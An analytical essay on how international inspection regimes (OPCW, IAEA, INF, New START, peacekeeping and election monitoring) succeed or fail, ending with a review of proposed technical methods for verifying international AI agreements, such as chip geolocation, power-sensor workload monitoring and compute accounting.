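Member states restored Syria's rights anyway. Under the terms of the 2021 suspension, Syria had to complete every measure that the council demanded, according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). In July 2026 the council instead cited a "significant change in circumstances" and acted by consensus, with 67 states sponsoring the decision, according to DW. Rewarding cooperation before the work was finished is probably sensible, since Syria says it has neither the money nor the expertise to finish alone, but it leaves the council with less leverage if the new government becomes less helpful.

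### Special inspections and North Korea's refusal

The IAEA has hardly used its power to carry out special inspections, although the obstacles that have stopped challenge inspections should matter less here because no state has to accuse another. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA's board reaffirmed that the agency could carry out special inspections in states that had accepted full safeguards. The IAEA Bulletin reports that some governments had regarded any search for undeclared material as a "fishing expedition" and were uneasy about tips from foreign intelligence.

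The Washington Institute counted two attempts. In 1992 Romania's new government invited the agency to examine plutonium experiments that the communist dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu had concealed. The inspection took place within months and caused no dispute, because the accusation was against Ceaușescu, who was dead.

North Korea was the real test of the IAEA's power to request special inspections. It gave the agency its first declaration of nuclear material in May 1992, and inspectors soon found that its plutonium and its nuclear waste did not match. Reprocessing spent fuel produces both, in proportions that depend on how and when the work was done, so the mismatch suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. The IAEA asked to see two sites that seemed to hold waste. North Korea refused, and in February 1993 the director general, Hans Blix, formally requested a special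 inspection. North Korea refused that as well, and the next month it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the known plutonium programme but postponed the inspection. The inspection never took place, and North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

The agency's ordinary measurements had worked here, and other governments could tell from the refusal that something was wrong. But the special inspection power could not get inspectors in. The episode may also have made the agency more cautious about asking again. When it wanted to see two suspected sites in Iran in 2020, it used the Additional Protocol, under which requests for access are more routine.

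### At the gate of a missile factory

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile. The factory at Votkinsk, in the Ural region, had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked much the same. Both travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars. Satellite images could show a train leaving the factory but not which missile was on board.

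According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official American history, the solution was to let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at the factory gate, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could never enter the plant, but they weighed and measured what came out, and could use an imaging machine to see the length and diameter of a missile inside its canister. The second stage of an SS-20 was 2.87 metres long and that of an SS-25 was 3.07 metres. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also have a canister opened, without giving advance notice of which one. The first 24 Americans arrived on 2 July 1988, the same day that 21 Soviet inspectors took up their posts outside a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah.

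The arrangement survived a serious dispute. In March 1990 Soviet officials, who had not yet accepted the Americans' X-ray scanner, took three missile railcars out of the plant without letting the inspectors scan them. The American commander recorded a violation and had one canister opened, and the US secretary of state protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at Votkinsk agreeing on procedures, and the scanner was working before the end of the month. Both governments were negotiating a larger treaty and wanted this one to succeed.

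By May 2001, when the right to inspect expired, the United States had made 540 inspections under the treaty and its partners 311, according to a statement published by the State Department's International Information Programs. Russian inspectors left Magna. An American team stayed at Votkinsk under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, but Russia never used its matching right under that treaty, the Arms Control Association reported.

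The ban had no end date, but the inspections ended in 2001. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* explains that the parties relied on satellites after that. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and when the treaty collapsed in 2019 neither side had inspectors who could settle the dispute. Extending the old inspections might not have helped, because inspectors at the gate of a ballistic missile plant would not have seen a cruise missile made elsewhere.

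### New START and the uses of a quota

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year, down from 28 under START I, although the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that one New START inspection could cover what had taken two under START I. Ten of the 18 were for bases with deployed weapons and eight for sites with only undeployed ones. Each side used all 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By early 2019 they had carried out 294 between them, FAS reported, about as many as the quota allowed.

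At a missile base, the hosts first had to declare how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile to check, and the hosts could not know in advance which it would be. If one missile in ten carried an undeclared warhead, one inspection of a randomly chosen missile would have a 10% chance of exposing the cheating, and ten inspections would have about a 65% chance. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) says that the risk of exposure could deter false declarations and that satellites could not supply the same information as inspections.

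Such a quota also solves the main problem with challenge inspections, which is that requesting one means making an accusation before there is evidence for it. An American official who had suspicions about a particular base could send inspectors there without revealing them, because Russia would see the visit only as one of the year's 18.

Reciprocity adds a penalty that requires no vote, because a government that turns inspectors away can expect to lose its own inspections of the other side. Iran doesn't face this penalty, since it has no inspectors in the United States. In practice, the United States and Russia kept pace with each other. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, told reporters that when Russia announced an inspection, the United States would announce one about a day later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

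The penalty works only while both sides want the visits. The United States and Russia agreed to stop inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and began discussing how to resume them in mid-2021. In August 2022, six months into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, Russia cited difficulties in getting equal access to American sites. The United States replied that it had been ready to receive Russian inspectors since June and that Russia had not tried to send any.

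In February 2023 President Putin suspended New START, citing American support for Ukraine, and Russia stopped sending data about its forces. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists what Washington did in return. In March it withheld its own twice-yearly data. In June it stopped notifying Russia of weapons movements and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Washington described these steps as reversible and meant to bring Russia back, but Russia did not return, and each step left it with less to gain by returning. Russia may also have had less to lose from the start, because the United States publishes far more about its nuclear forces than Russia does.

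Both governments said they would respect the limits. In its report on 2024, the State Department was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded them on a large scale, but thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year. *The End of New START*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, notes that the department could not confirm compliance with that limit in three consecutive reports.

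New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, without verification, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington did not answer before it expired. Russian officials now say they will discuss arms control only as part of a broader improvement in relations. FAS's *The Aftermath* calls it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's bases soon.

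### Schedules and accusations

Across these treaties, inspectors use the powers that run on a schedule or quota, but mostly do not use those that require an accusation. Raw counts exaggerate the difference. Emergencies are rare, so a power meant for them may be working well even if it is seldom used, and 200 visits to law-abiding chemical plants may reveal less than one visit to the right bunker. It is better to compare the number of requests with the number of serious suspicions. Challenge inspections are still badly underused by that measure, because governments voiced suspicions about Iran and Syria for years and never requested one.

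The attribution team in Syria shows that the need to accuse someone does not always stop an inspection power from being used. The team exists to make accusations and has made them repeatedly. Member states took the political risk once, in 2018, and since then staff have been able to open cases without a government sponsoring each one. In Sudan, where a government would have to come forward, nothing comparable has happened. Removing the need for a sponsor is not always enough, however. The IAEA's director general can also request a special inspection without one, but the North Korean case showed the risk of doing so.

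Scheduled inspections also fail when relations collapse. Russia ended New START's inspections as easily as it could have refused a challenge inspection. Arias has warned that dangerous conditions, travel costs and restrictions in several countries may prevent the OPCW from completing its industry inspections for 2026. The main advantage of a schedule is that inspections continue unless someone stops them, and New START lost that advantage with the pause of 2020. After that, inspections could resume only if both governments agreed, and by August 2022 Russia no longer wanted them to.

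## Audits, leaks and testimony: what missions leave out of their reports

Even after inspectors get into a site, they depend on governments that may prefer a milder report of what they found. The host government issues their visas and clears their patrols, member states vote on the mission's mandate and budget, and home governments choose the seconded staff and can recall them. A mission that reports its findings plainly could therefore lose its access, its mandate renewal and some of its staff.

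Missions are most tempted to soften a report when nobody is likely to act on it. Suppose a head of mission expects that naming the army behind an attack will get patrols cancelled for a month. Losing the patrols may be worth it if the report would also bring heavy pressure on that army, but not if the mission's backers have ignored the last five such reports. Weak responses therefore lead to vaguer reports, which give the backers even less reason to respond.

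Readers can rarely tell from a published report what a mission left out, because a softened account of a serious attack looks much like an accurate account of a minor one. Evidence of omissions comes from audits, leaked files and former staff.

### Darfur: how attackers became "unidentified"

The clearest case is UNAMID, the joint peacekeeping mission of the African Union and the UN in Darfur, western Sudan. Aicha Elbasri was its spokesperson for eight months in 2012 and 2013. After resigning, she told the magazine Foreign Policy how the mission had covered up crimes by government forces. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court asked for an inquiry, and in July 2014 the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, appointed a review team.

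The team examined 16 incidents from Elbasri's time in the job. It followed the paperwork on each from the field to the mission's headquarters, then to New York and, for significant incidents, to the Security Council. The United Nations' *Report of the Review Team into Allegations of Manipulation of Reporting* (2014) rejects her allegations in 11 cases, because other documents contradicted them or the team interpreted the events differently. It faults the reporting of the other five.

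| Place | What the mission knew | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Tawilla | Pro-government forces had attacked four villages, with rapes and looting | It never sent its verification report to New York, so the Security Council did not get the findings |
| Kushina | The government had threatened to bomb a UN convoy from the air | The threat, and the presence of a UN arms expert in the convoy |
| Hashaba | There was reasonable evidence that Sudan's Border Guards had joined an attack and committed abuses | The Border Guards' involvement |
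| Sigili | Government militiamen had threatened to kill members of the Zaghawa ethnic group travelling with a patrol | The threat. The mission said the patrol had run out of time at a checkpoint |
| Muhajeria | There was considerable evidence that pro-government forces had carried out a fatal attack on a UN base | The first of two attacks that night, in public statements. UN headquarters called the attackers "unidentified assailants" |

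In some incidents, early versions of a report named suspected government or pro-government forces, while versions higher up the hierarchy referred to "armed men in military uniform". The mission said it could not be certain who they were. But Sudan's government routinely denied access to patrols that tried to verify attacks on civilians, so a rule intended to keep reports accurate let it protect its forces from being named.

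Staff also feared reprisals such as travel restrictions and visa delays. The mission's head of communications never got a Sudanese visa and had to work from Addis Ababa. The review team cancelled its own visit to Darfur after its visas came late, and worked by telephone, video and email instead. It concluded that good relations with the government had become "an end in itself", the kind of loss of purpose Barnett and Finnemore would expect in a bureaucracy. The team also found that the mission sent very few confidential cables about incidents involving government forces, and that UN procedures failed to keep such cables secret. Officials in Darfur may have kept quiet partly because they expected staff in New York to leak their reports.

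The review found no evidence of an intentional cover-up. Jerome Tubiana, the Crisis Group's Sudan analyst, questioned that finding in an interview with VICE News, asking whether a mission's choice not to report to headquarters did not amount to a cover-up. One of the five cases was Hashaba, where documents that Elbasri leaked put the civilian deaths from a bombardment as high as 100. CTV News' *Darfur mission held back information on crimes vs civilians* reports that the UN's statement on the review did not lay blame or mention punishment. UN News' *Ban ‘deeply troubled’ by findings of review of allegations of misreporting* (2014) reports that Ban promised "full and accurate reporting" in future.

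The team's account of which information went missing is stronger than its conclusion about motive, because officials seldom write down that they are hiding something. The motive mattered less to the Security Council, which lacked the information either way. The Council learned the full story of Kushina only because the arms expert in the convoy belonged to a separate UN panel, which filed its own report. A second body that can report without the mission's approval is a useful safeguard.

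### Hebron: reports that only governments read

Some missions try to protect their access by keeping their findings confidential. The Temporary International Presence in Hebron (TIPH), in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, did so for 22 years. After an Israeli settler murdered 29 Palestinians in a Hebron mosque in February 1994, Palestinian negotiators demanded an international presence. Israel reluctantly agreed but kept the UN out. After two short-lived versions, the lasting mission began in 1997 with unarmed observers from Norway, Denmark, Italy, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey. Israel and the Palestinian Authority had to agree to renew it every six months.

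The observers sent reports of incidents to the Israeli army and the Palestinian police. They also sent a longer assessment to Israel's foreign ministry and the Palestinian Authority every three months, and a report to the six sponsoring states every two weeks. None of these reports were made public. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *The impact of Third-Party Mechanisms in conflict resolution*, a collection of essays on the mission, explains that the mission's leaders thought confidentiality would keep both sides engaged and stop other groups from misusing the reports. Most of the mission's legal advisers also avoided stating that Israel had broken the law, and instead asked the authorities how they thought an incident fitted the relevant legal standards.

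This helped keep the mission in Hebron, although Israel still kept it out of some areas, including around the mosque. It also brought small results. When observers told an Israeli liaison officer that someone could not get through a checkpoint, the officer could sometimes solve the problem on the spot.

The formal reports achieved much less. For one of the essays, the legal scholar Anna Andersson gathered the experiences of 15 former legal advisers, nearly half of all those who had held the post. They said that Israeli authorities usually did not answer the reports, answered late or avoided the issue, except after certain very serious incidents. The committee of Israeli and Palestinian officers that was supposed to discuss the reports stopped meeting after the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. The observers wrote so many reports that serious cases risked getting lost, and for more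 than half of its life the mission had no digital system to track them. One adviser said that without diplomatic backing "you are just a player that can be ignored," and several blamed the sponsoring states for failing to press Israel.

In December 2018 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published parts of a confidential summary of the mission's first 20 years, based on some 40,000 incident reports. The summary concluded that Israel severely and regularly breached Palestinians' right to non-discrimination by limiting their movement in Hebron. It also treated the Israeli settlements in the city as a violation of international law. On 28 January 2019 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that he would not renew the mission, saying he would not allow an international force that acted against Israel.

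The leak was probably not the main reason the mission ended. Karin Aggestam, a political scientist who served in the mission in 2000, calls it a contributing factor in her essay for the Norwegian Refugee Council and gives more weight to the observers' clashes with settlers. Israel National News quoted a police report that accused the observers of "deliberately creating friction to justify their salaries", and noted that one of them had struck a ten-year-old Jewish boy. Peace Now, an Israeli group that opposes the settlements, replied that the same police report showed settlers attacking the observers, and that the government was really bothered by the observers' criticism. Settlers had opposed the mission for years, and Israel could have ended it at any renewal, so the leak may only have made it easier to act on an existing wish to end the mission.

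The 65 remaining observers left on 31 January. *Dignity denied*, a report by the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, says that settler attacks and clashes with Israeli forces increased in the Israeli-controlled part of Hebron during 2019. The timing suggests that the observers had restrained some violence, but one year is a short period for comparison. For much of the mission's life, its reports had almost no effect on Israeli policy, and the end of confidentiality did not change that. No sponsoring state could make Israel respond to the summary or keep the observers.

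### Verdicts on flawed elections

Election monitoring offers evidence from hundreds of missions. Several organisations often judge the same vote, so researchers can compare their verdicts. The political scientist Judith Kelley collected data on 1,324 national elections between 1975 and 2004, about a third of which had international monitors. She used the US State Department's human rights reports as a second opinion.

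Kelley (2012), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, used the assessment of the strictest organisation present at each election. These organisations found moderate or high levels of problems in more than half of the monitored elections, and even "moderate" meant serious irregularities. Yet they judged only a little over a fifth of elections unacceptable. Some of this gap is reasonable, since irregularities do not always change the result. Kelley also found many cases in which organisations were too lenient, but none in which they had invented fraud.

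She then checked how often each organisation criticised elections that other monitors or the State Department considered highly problematic, and classed those that did so at least half the time as "high quality". Eight met this modest standard, including the OSCE, the European Parliament and the Carter Center, an American charity. Elections were acceptable 61% of the time when a high-quality monitor was present, compared with 49% when only low-quality monitors were present and 48% when there were none. The better monitors may have improved elections, but they may also have gone to countries that were already more willing to hold fair ones.

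*D-Minus Elections* (Kelley 2009), an earlier analysis of 591 missions, tested why monitors endorse bad elections. After allowing as far as possible for each election's irregularities, Kelley found that verdicts still reflected the interests of the monitors' member states or donors. Monitors were also more lenient when they feared violence or wanted to encourage a country's progress towards democracy. Kelley's later paper adds that regional organisations with more undemocratic members were the least neutral. Heavy investment can also distort a verdict. In Bosnia in 1996, the OSCE supervised an election that its member states wanted to present as a success.

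Dodsworth (2018), in *Double standards*, tested these explanations on 633 elections with Western observers between 1991 and 2012. The observers were less likely to allege significant fraud in sub-Saharan Africa than in elections of the same quality elsewhere. Until 2001, leniency towards countries that were making progress explained part of the difference. After that, the risk of violence discouraged allegations everywhere, but did not explain why Africa was treated differently. There was weaker evidence that observers protected their governments' military allies. Allegations of fraud were more likely where aid was higher, although critics have long suspected that donors tone down reports to protect aid programmes.

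Some organisations were reluctant to let anyone check their work. Duke Today's *In Search of Free and Fair Elections* (2012) recounts that Kelley exchanged nearly 200 emails with the European Union and almost had to sue for records she was entitled to see. An employee of another organisation told her he was holding the report she wanted but had orders to say it did not exist. The OSCE was cooperative, though she was the first person to request its reports on post-communist elections in the early 1990s.

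Election observers, like arms inspectors, need an invitation and answer to governments with other interests at stake. But observers must judge an election within days, often while crowds wait for the verdict, whereas inspectors can usually take months. Inspectors can also rely on physical evidence such as uranium particles, which leaves less room for opinion than a disorderly polling station. A government can also invite several election monitors and quote the most favorable verdict. *Competing Verdicts* (Donno, Davutoglu and colleagues, 2023) found that conflicting verdicts reduced protests and other disputes after elections in 115 countries, so a government that plans to cheat gains from inviting more monitors. The IAEA and the OPCW have no such competitors. Kelley's results are therefore evidence that political interests can affect a verdict, but weaker evidence of how often they affect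 an inspection report.

### UNSCOM and American intelligence

A mission can also damage itself by serving one member too closely. In Iraq, UNSCOM needed intelligence from governments because the Iraqis kept moving documents and equipment, and most of its inspectors were on loan from those governments. From 1996 some of its teams carried devices to intercept the radio traffic of the units that hid the material. Those units also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could help anyone who wanted to overthrow him.

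In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Saddam Hussein's security forces. In March The Washington Post reported that American agents had hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system without telling the mission's leaders. One member of the Security Council had apparently received information that UNSCOM never gave the council. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied allowing the mission to be used for espionage. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had resigned in August 1998, said that the United States had taken over the eavesdropping for its own purposes.

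Much of this came from unnamed officials, and Ritter had quarrelled with both Butler and Washington. The most credible support came in 2002, when Rolf Ekéus, who had led UNSCOM until 1997, said that the United States and other governments had pressed inspectors for information outside their mandate, including Saddam's whereabouts.

Iraq had obstructed inspectors from the beginning, so the spying did not cause its resistance. But the spying gave substance to an accusation Iraq had made for years, and made it harder for other governments to defend the mission. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, hired inspectors as UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence services but insisted that they would get nothing in exchange. This protected the inspectors' independence better but risked bringing in fewer tips.

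### The dispute over Douma

Critics accuse the OPCW of suppressing evidence to please Western governments. In March 2019 its fact-finding mission reported on the April 2018 attack in Douma, a Syrian town that rebels then held. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two months later, an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, leaked. He thought two gas cylinders found at the scene had more likely been placed there by hand than dropped from an aircraft. This would suggest that the government's opponents had staged the attack.

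A second inspector, Brendan Whelan, had emailed managers in June 2018 to complain that a draft of the interim report misrepresented the evidence by overstating the case for chlorine and omitting doubts about whether chlorine could explain the victims' symptoms. WikiLeaks published his email in November 2019. Both men said the OPCW had left out findings that did not fit its conclusion.

The OPCW investigated the leaks and replied in February 2020. Arias, its director-general, said the two men were not whistleblowers, but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. According to the OPCW, Henderson had not been a member of the fact-finding mission and had played only a minor part, while Whelan had left before most of the analysis was done. Outside experts whom the mission had asked to study the cylinders had reached a different conclusion from Henderson's. The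 dissenters disputed this account of their roles.

In January 2023 the OPCW's attribution team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people. The team examined the theory that someone staged the attack and found no support for it. It investigated for longer and had more evidence than Henderson, so his conclusion about the cylinders is probably wrong.

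The 2023 finding does not establish whether managers treated the objections fairly. The 2019 report could have described Henderson's analysis and explained why the team rejected it. Because it did neither, Russia and Syria could present the leak as proof of suppression, and readers had to compare a finished report with an internal document that nobody had publicly answered.

### Confidential or public

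The best argument for confidentiality is that a government can correct its conduct without admitting fault in public. A mission that expects to stay can raise the same problem again next month. Publicity can also be dangerous. *The Risks of Election Observation* (von Borzyskowski 2019) found that observers' public criticism can fuel violence after elections in Africa. For the same reason, Kelley advises monitors to keep a lower profile where violence is likely.

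The best argument for publishing is that confidential reports are easy to ignore, as the observers in Hebron learned. Publication lets journalists, opposition parties and other governments apply pressure when the official recipients will not. It also makes it harder for managers to soften a finding, because witnesses can compare the report with what they saw. But publication does not guarantee a response. The OSCE published its reports from Ukraine almost every day, and violations still had few consequences.

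Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish between keeping findings from the public and keeping them from the governments that sent the mission. The argument for discretion did not justify keeping the Tawilla findings from the Security Council, which could have discussed them in a closed meeting. The Darfur review recommended that the mission send its verification and investigation reports to New York automatically. This would also protect staff, because a mission chief who must send a report is harder to blame for sending it.

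A mission can keep its findings from the public for a limited time. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which visits prisoners of war, raises abuses privately with the authorities but reserves the right to condemn them publicly if they continue. A treaty could instead set a deadline, after which the mission would publish any serious finding the inspected state had not answered. This would give the state a reason to reply, though it might also admit fewer inspectors.

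### What insiders cannot tell us

We know about these cases because somebody leaked a document, resigned or agreed to an interview. A mission with no known scandal may be honest, or its staff may be loyal, afraid or used to leaving things out. Even Kelley's large dataset has this problem. Kelley could verify that 47 African Union missions to national elections took place, but had no reports from any of them.

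People who leak also choose what to leak, and may have seen only part of an investigation. The Darfur team rejected most of Elbasri's allegations, though the five it partly upheld were serious. Five out of 16 does not mean that UNAMID weakened 31% of its reports, because Elbasri selected incidents she considered suspicious. The true share could be much lower, but her selection also left out any incidents that never reached her.

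A random audit would give a better estimate. Auditors could draw 100 patrol reports at random from a mission's files and trace each one to headquarters, as the Darfur team did. If managers had weakened 5% of all reports, the auditors would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. They would still miss anything that patrols had learned not to write down, so they would also need to interview the patrols.

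## Technical studies: can an AI agreement be verified?

The auditors of the Darfur mission could trace an incident because the mission had kept its paperwork. An AI inspectorate would need a comparable record of what thousands of chips did over many months, one that the chips' owner could not secretly alter. Inspectors would want to know where the chips are, what they are running, how large a training run is, and what the finished model can do.

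Researchers have proposed ways to verify an AI agreement but have tested few of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on published work and 18 interviews with experts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also rely mainly on earlier literature. Such studies are good evidence of what engineers think they could build, but they provide only weak evidence of what would happen if a government tried to defeat it.

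### Where the chips are

In the simplest method, which Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors visit a data centre, count its chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. They could start immediately if the owner let them in.

A remote method relies on the speed of light:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key in each chip.
2. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
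3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server times the reply.

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km from it. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot speed one up. The method's weak point is the chip's key, because anyone who extracts it can answer from a different device. Ansari expects software versions of this method soon, and cites an estimate that they would cost less than $1 million over several years.

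Both methods cover only chips that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that enforcement would probably fail first in the search for hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

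Satellites can find the largest data centres. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000-chip detection limit rests on a single open study, whose software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government hiding a site will also make it harder to find.

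Inspectors also could not rely on watching only the best-known developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide.

### What the chips are running

The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers (inference). If an agreement allowed inference but restricted training, inspectors would need to tell the two apart without reading the owner's code.

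*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports one of the few real trials. Kimpson clamped a sensor around the power supply of a single chip and recorded the current while the chip did its declared work, which meant either running inference or sitting idle. A statistical model learned the normal pattern of that current. Kimpson then hid short bursts of training among the inference, and the monitor caught all 188 that he scored, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

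The result is impressive for a sensor with no access to the code, but the chip was training a very small model, and a frontier data centre has tens of thousands of chips. At the same false-alarm rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm, and inspectors could ignore alarms that affected only one chip, but nobody has shown that the method works across a whole data centre.

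The monitor also depends on a baseline that hasn't been tampered with. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. A test with ordinary training did not reveal the fault, because the monitor still detected that kind. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chips while recording the baseline.

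Kimpson did not test an operator who studies the detector and adapts to it. He reports that an earlier detector, which had learned from labelled examples of training, identified 98% of workloads correctly but caught only 43% of training workloads when they were disguised in one way it had not seen.

### How large a training run is

Inspectors could measure a training run with compute accounting, which resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. The developer logs every job its chips do. During training, it saves copies of the model's weights, the numbers the model learns, and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy. The inspectors pick a few stretches of the run at random, repeat them on computers that both sides trust, and check that they get nearly the same weights. They then subtract the confirmed work from the total the site could have done, and the site passes if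 the remainder is too small for a banned run.

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly an H100's rate in training. Over a year the site could do about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. A secret run of 10^26 would use 8% of that, so inspectors would have to account for more than 92% of the site's work to rule it out. This may be achievable. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a similar system of company logs in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

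A cheat could also split a training run among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. Text for customers would still get through, but the much larger updates that chips exchange in training would not. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. Ansari is more doubtful about such limits, because start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents over ordinary internet connections.

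### What a model can do

Inspectors might also need to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. They would first compare the model's fingerprint with that of the version in use, so that the developer could not substitute a weaker one, and then test the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps.

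Any competent laboratory can measure how enriched a particle of uranium is, but AI capability has no comparable unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every available measure tracks something related to capability rather than capability itself, so equal increases in a score need not mean equal increases in ability. A low score is especially hard to interpret, because the model may be incapable or the testers may have failed to bring out what it can do. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says that in 2026 the abilities of AI systems are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

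An agreement could avoid some of this difficulty by requiring specific tests instead of a level of safety. Inspectors could then confirm that the developer ran the tests and reported the results honestly. Scientists would still need to determine whether passing the tests made the model safe.

### What could start now

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, with taps on the network between chips for one and sensors that measure things like power for the other. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to expose a violation by itself, so anyone cheating would have to evade all six.

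If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 87.5% chance. But the layers may not be independent, because a government that controls a data centre can both tamper with its sensors and frighten its employees. Baker and colleagues accept that governments will probably be able to get around the layers that depend on chips and devices until engineers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people are closer to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work in a country where informants risk prison.

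Scher and Thiergart argue mainly that physical access can often make up for immature technology. If inspectors can stay in the building, count the chips and watch the cables, they have less need for a chip that reports on itself. Scher and Thiergart expect most of their methods to take years of research. Their caution is more credible because both work at MIRI, an institute that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, so they have a reason to hope that verification is possible. However, relying on physical access leaves diplomats with the problem of keeping it. Governments have repeatedly withdrawn access from observers and inspectors, and a method that needs constant access stops working when they do.

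Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Ansari based the ratings on published descriptions, not tests. The table combines these ratings with the other studies' estimates.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | What is at a declared site | Usable now, with access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden projects, false declarations | Usable now, effectiveness uncertain |
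| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | Usable now, above about 10 megawatts |
| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where a chip is | Near term |
| Power sensors | Whether a chip does its declared work | Small trials |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the developer's log is true | Needs research and trusted computers |
| Meters inside chips | How many operations a chip performs | Up to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread |

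Some useful work needs no new technology or permission. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. Krawec suggests that independent researchers could soon build their own version of the IAEA's database of news, scientific papers and trade information. She rates compulsory lists of data-centre hardware as technically simple but much less feasible, because no organisation has the authority to demand them.

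### How a threshold goes stale

Many proposed rules apply to training runs above a certain number of operations. This number is a stand-in for capability, but the capability it corresponds to keeps changing as developers find more efficient methods.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, C, and modelled it as

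C = k ln F + b

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their central estimates, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give a factor of about six.

After two years at that rate, the factor is 36, so work that once took 10^26 operations takes about 2.8 × 10^24. The table shows the effect for a site with 10,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example, which is about the smallest site that satellites can reliably find.

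| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after two years | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 290 days |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 days |
| Fiftyfold | 4 × 10^22 | Under 3 hours |

In the sixfold case, a site with only 1,000 chips could finish the run in less than three months. At the site with 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to account for about 99.8% of a year's work instead of 92%. Efficiency gains therefore make the rule outdated and violations harder to detect.

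The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had suitable data from only three families of models, and their estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. On this evidence, no treaty could safely fix a yearly reduction of the threshold in its text, but leaving the threshold unchanged would mean relying on the lowest estimate being right.

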